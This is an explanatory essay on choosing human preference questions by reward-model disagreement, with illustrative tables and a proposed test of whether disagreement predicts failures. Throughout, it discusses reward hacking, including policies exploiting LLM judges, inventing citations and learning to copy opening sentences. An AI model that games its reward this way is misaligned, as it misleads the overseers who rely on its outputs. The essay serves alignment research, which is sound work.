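Researchers have used disagreement between models to choose questions almost since deep reinforcement learning from human preferences began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people to compare clips lasting one or two seconds. They trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This worked better than choosing pairs at random on many tasks, but worse on some. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested estimating the value of each answer instead.

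The timing of the questions made a clearer difference. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on for a very long time. Comparisons of early behaviour didn't cover what the agent did later, which is the reason to keep asking as a policy changes.

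Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that choosing comparisons by disagreement among language reward models worked no better than choosing them at random. They started from about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and hid the answers. They then repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the one that a selection rule scored as most informative, until the reward models had 4,096 answers. The result was the same on other Reddit summaries and on summaries of news articles.

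To see why, they replaced the human answers with those of a model whose choice probabilities they knew, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three models, and at best 0.36 with 42. They suspect the models were too alike because all came from the same pretrained network. This fits the later evidence that separate pretraining produces more varied reward models than new fine-tuning seeds do.

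Recent results are still mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when training policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs. It tested only one selection strategy, and suggests that active selection can add little when the new responses are varied and the model is well pretrained. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) reports that its selection methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets. It argues that the usual statistical criteria for choosing questions don't suit comparisons.

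These experiments mostly measure how fast a reward model or policy improves on average. That measure suits the goal of saving money on labels, but it is a weak test of whether asking people questions can prevent reward hacking. A hundred answers about invented citations might stop a policy from inventing them without changing average accuracy. The low correlation that Gleave and Irving found is more worrying, because it means their ensembles often failed to flag their own errors.

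### Disagreement, information and reach

One reason for poor results is that models tend to disagree most about pairs of nearly equal value, where the choice hardly matters. *S-EPOA* (2024) proves that, under simple assumptions, disagreement rises as the true values of two options get closer. Suppose each model's estimate of the score gap between two options has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true gap is 2, about 98% of the models rank the pair correctly. If it is zero, they split evenly. A developer who asks people about the most evenly split pairs will therefore collect many answers about near-ties.

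*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares two ways of choosing. The simpler one counts votes. If a share p of the models prefers the first response, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest when the vote is evenly split. The other is expected information gain, which can be written as

H(average of the pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that model i gives to the first response winning, and H is entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. An answer is informative if the models together are unsure what a rater will choose but each model alone is fairly sure.

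Neither measure takes account of whether the policy will ever write the responses. A developer can include this by multiplying the expected information by the share of the policy's later responses that raise the same question. Here are three invented pairs, with half the models making each prediction:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Vote disagreement | Expected information | Share of later responses | Information × share |
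|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar jokes | 52% or 48% | 0.25 | 0.001 bits | 2% | 0.00002 |
| Two answers in an invented alphabet | 95% or 5% | 0.25 | 0.71 bits | 0.01% | 0.00007 |
| A blunt and a gentle medical answer | 80% or 20% | 0.25 | 0.28 bits | 2% | 0.006 |

Vote counts don't distinguish the three pairs. Ranking them by expected information puts the invented alphabet first, but also accounting for the share puts the medical answers far ahead. A developer should also give extra weight to rare cases that could do serious harm, which none of these columns reflects.

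*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) provides some evidence that it matters which cases a policy reaches. The researchers trained policies against language models acting as judges, on problems with known answers, and tracked families of wrong answers that a judge might accept. They included one judge as a positive control because they expected a policy to be able to exploit it. A policy trained against that judge, without being seeded with such answers, produced only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never came to exploit the judge. Asking people about that weakness would have made little difference to that policy.

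The later share is hard to estimate in advance. Suppose one response in 10,000 cites an invented study, and one of the well-fitting reward models scores such responses 6 points above all others. By the formula for penalised training with τ = 1, the best policy under that model would invent studies in about 4% of its responses. Under a model that scores them the same as other responses, the share would stay at one in 10,000. A sensible developer would ask people about invented studies because the possible increase is large, even though the current policy almost never produces them.

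Real training doesn't follow the formula closely. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will take over, found that a policy that starts out hacking more often can take much longer to reach hacking in half its attempts. The same starting policy also reached that level at very different times under different training settings. A policy's current behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to its later behaviour.

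### Telling people what the question is about

Even a well-chosen pair can produce an uninformative answer if the rater focuses on the wrong thing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The robot then has good evidence about laptops and misleading evidence about people.

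The method sorts features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those the demonstrations left underspecified, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the third has almost no effect on the reward. It then chooses the questions it expects to be most informative. These mainly concern the underspecified features, where most of the remaining uncertainty lies. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

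In two simulated kitchen and desk scenes, starting from ten demonstrations, the method beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. The researchers then had 12 people answer ten questions per task, with and without the corrected starting beliefs and with and without explanations. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

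In simulations with a single underspecified feature, however, the explanations helped only at first, and performance declined as the answers accumulated. People who attend only to the distance from a person don't show how they would trade it off against spilling the coffee. One participant said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the highlighted feature over the others. For chatbot responses, a developer might first ask which answer is more accurate, then which is better overall.

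Merker and colleagues used a few known features and a linear reward, and in the user study they gave the system the correct list of underspecified features instead of having it find them. In the simulations, wrongly treating a well-taught feature as underspecified threw away useful evidence. A language model's responses differ in far more ways, so finding the underspecified features would be much harder. Still, the study is better evidence for targeted questions than the results on summaries are against them, because Merker and colleagues identified a specific gap and asked about it.

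### Answers that hide the problem

More answers help only if raters can tell which response is better. If they guess between a correct proof and one with a subtle mistake, their choices will settle around 50%, and the refitted models will all score the proofs about equally. If most raters choose the flawed proof because it is more polished, as in the earlier example of the polished but wrong answer, the models will all score it higher. Either way, the models no longer disagree, so the developer loses the only warning of a problem and is worse off than if the pair had been left disputed.

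Gleave and Irving describe earlier work in which a summarization model trained on 60,000 comparisons learned simply to copy an article's opening sentences. The earlier researchers blamed time pressure, because hurried raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. More comparisons made in the same hurry would have reinforced the copying.

A developer can check for this by mixing in similar pairs with known answers. If raters get only 55% of those right, the money is better spent on more time per question, expert raters or tools for checking claims. The added time per question is another reason to choose questions carefully. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work, but raters could spend an hour on each of a few hundred disputed pairs.

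No one will be able to judge some pairs. Christiano and colleagues let people say they couldn't compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the dataset. This avoids training on guesses, but a developer should keep a separate list of those pairs, since the reward model will still score such responses and the policy may learn to produce them.

### Testing the warning in advance

To show that disagreement between reward models gives a useful warning of failures, a developer has to make the predictions before looking for failures, because it is easy to find two reward models that disagree about a failure already known. The developer could fix a set of cases, each consisting of a prompt and a kind of response the policy might give, and record which ones near-equal reward models dispute. They would then train the policy in the usual way, without using those records, and have people who don't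 know which cases were flagged look for failures.

Suppose there are 2,000 cases and the results are as follows:

| | Policy fails | Policy does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as disputed | 26 | 174 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 1,786 | 1,800 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Recall, the share of failures that the developer had flagged, is 26/40, or 65%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that failed, is 26/200, or 13%. Only 2% of all cases failed, so flagging 200 at random would have caught about four failures instead of 26. Finding 26 failures in advance justifies also asking people about 174 harmless cases. The 14 missed failures would be worth examining more closely, since they may involve errors that all the models shared.

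Both figures are necessary because flagging every case would give 100% recall but only 2% precision. The recall estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 40 failures, and its 95% interval is about 50% to 78%. The interval would be wider if many of the failures came from one trick the policy had learned.

Random flagging is also too weak a baseline. Afrin and Shihab point out that responses with high disagreement may simply be longer, and they propose controls for length and ordinary difficulty. If flagging the 200 longest responses caught 25 of the 40 failures, there would be little reason to train an ensemble. A developer should also compare flagging by disagreement with flagging by high scores from a single reward model and flagging by a simple measure of novelty.

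No published study seems to have run this test on disputes between near-equal reward models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* comes closest. Before training, its researchers measured how exposed each judge was to each family of wrong answers. For later runs, they also recorded which family they expected the policy to exploit and a 90% window for when this would begin. They counted a family as exploited only if its accepted wrong answers rose at least five percentage points above their starting level in two consecutive checks, so a judge's existing errors didn't count as reward hacking. The study followed 462 patterns in its main runs and plots 14 cases of exploitation. A test of disagreement could copy this design but would need to record where the reward models conflict instead of measuring exposure.

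A good result would show that disagreement predicts failures, but not that asking people about the disputed cases prevents them. To test that, the developer would need to train two more policies, one after collecting answers on the 200 disputed cases and one after collecting answers on 200 random cases, and compare how often each fails on new prompts. Afrin and Shihab's protocol includes a similar comparison, but it labels the selected pairs with the judges' average score. Training on those labels would push the policy towards responses the judges score highly on average, but only people can say whether the judges are right.
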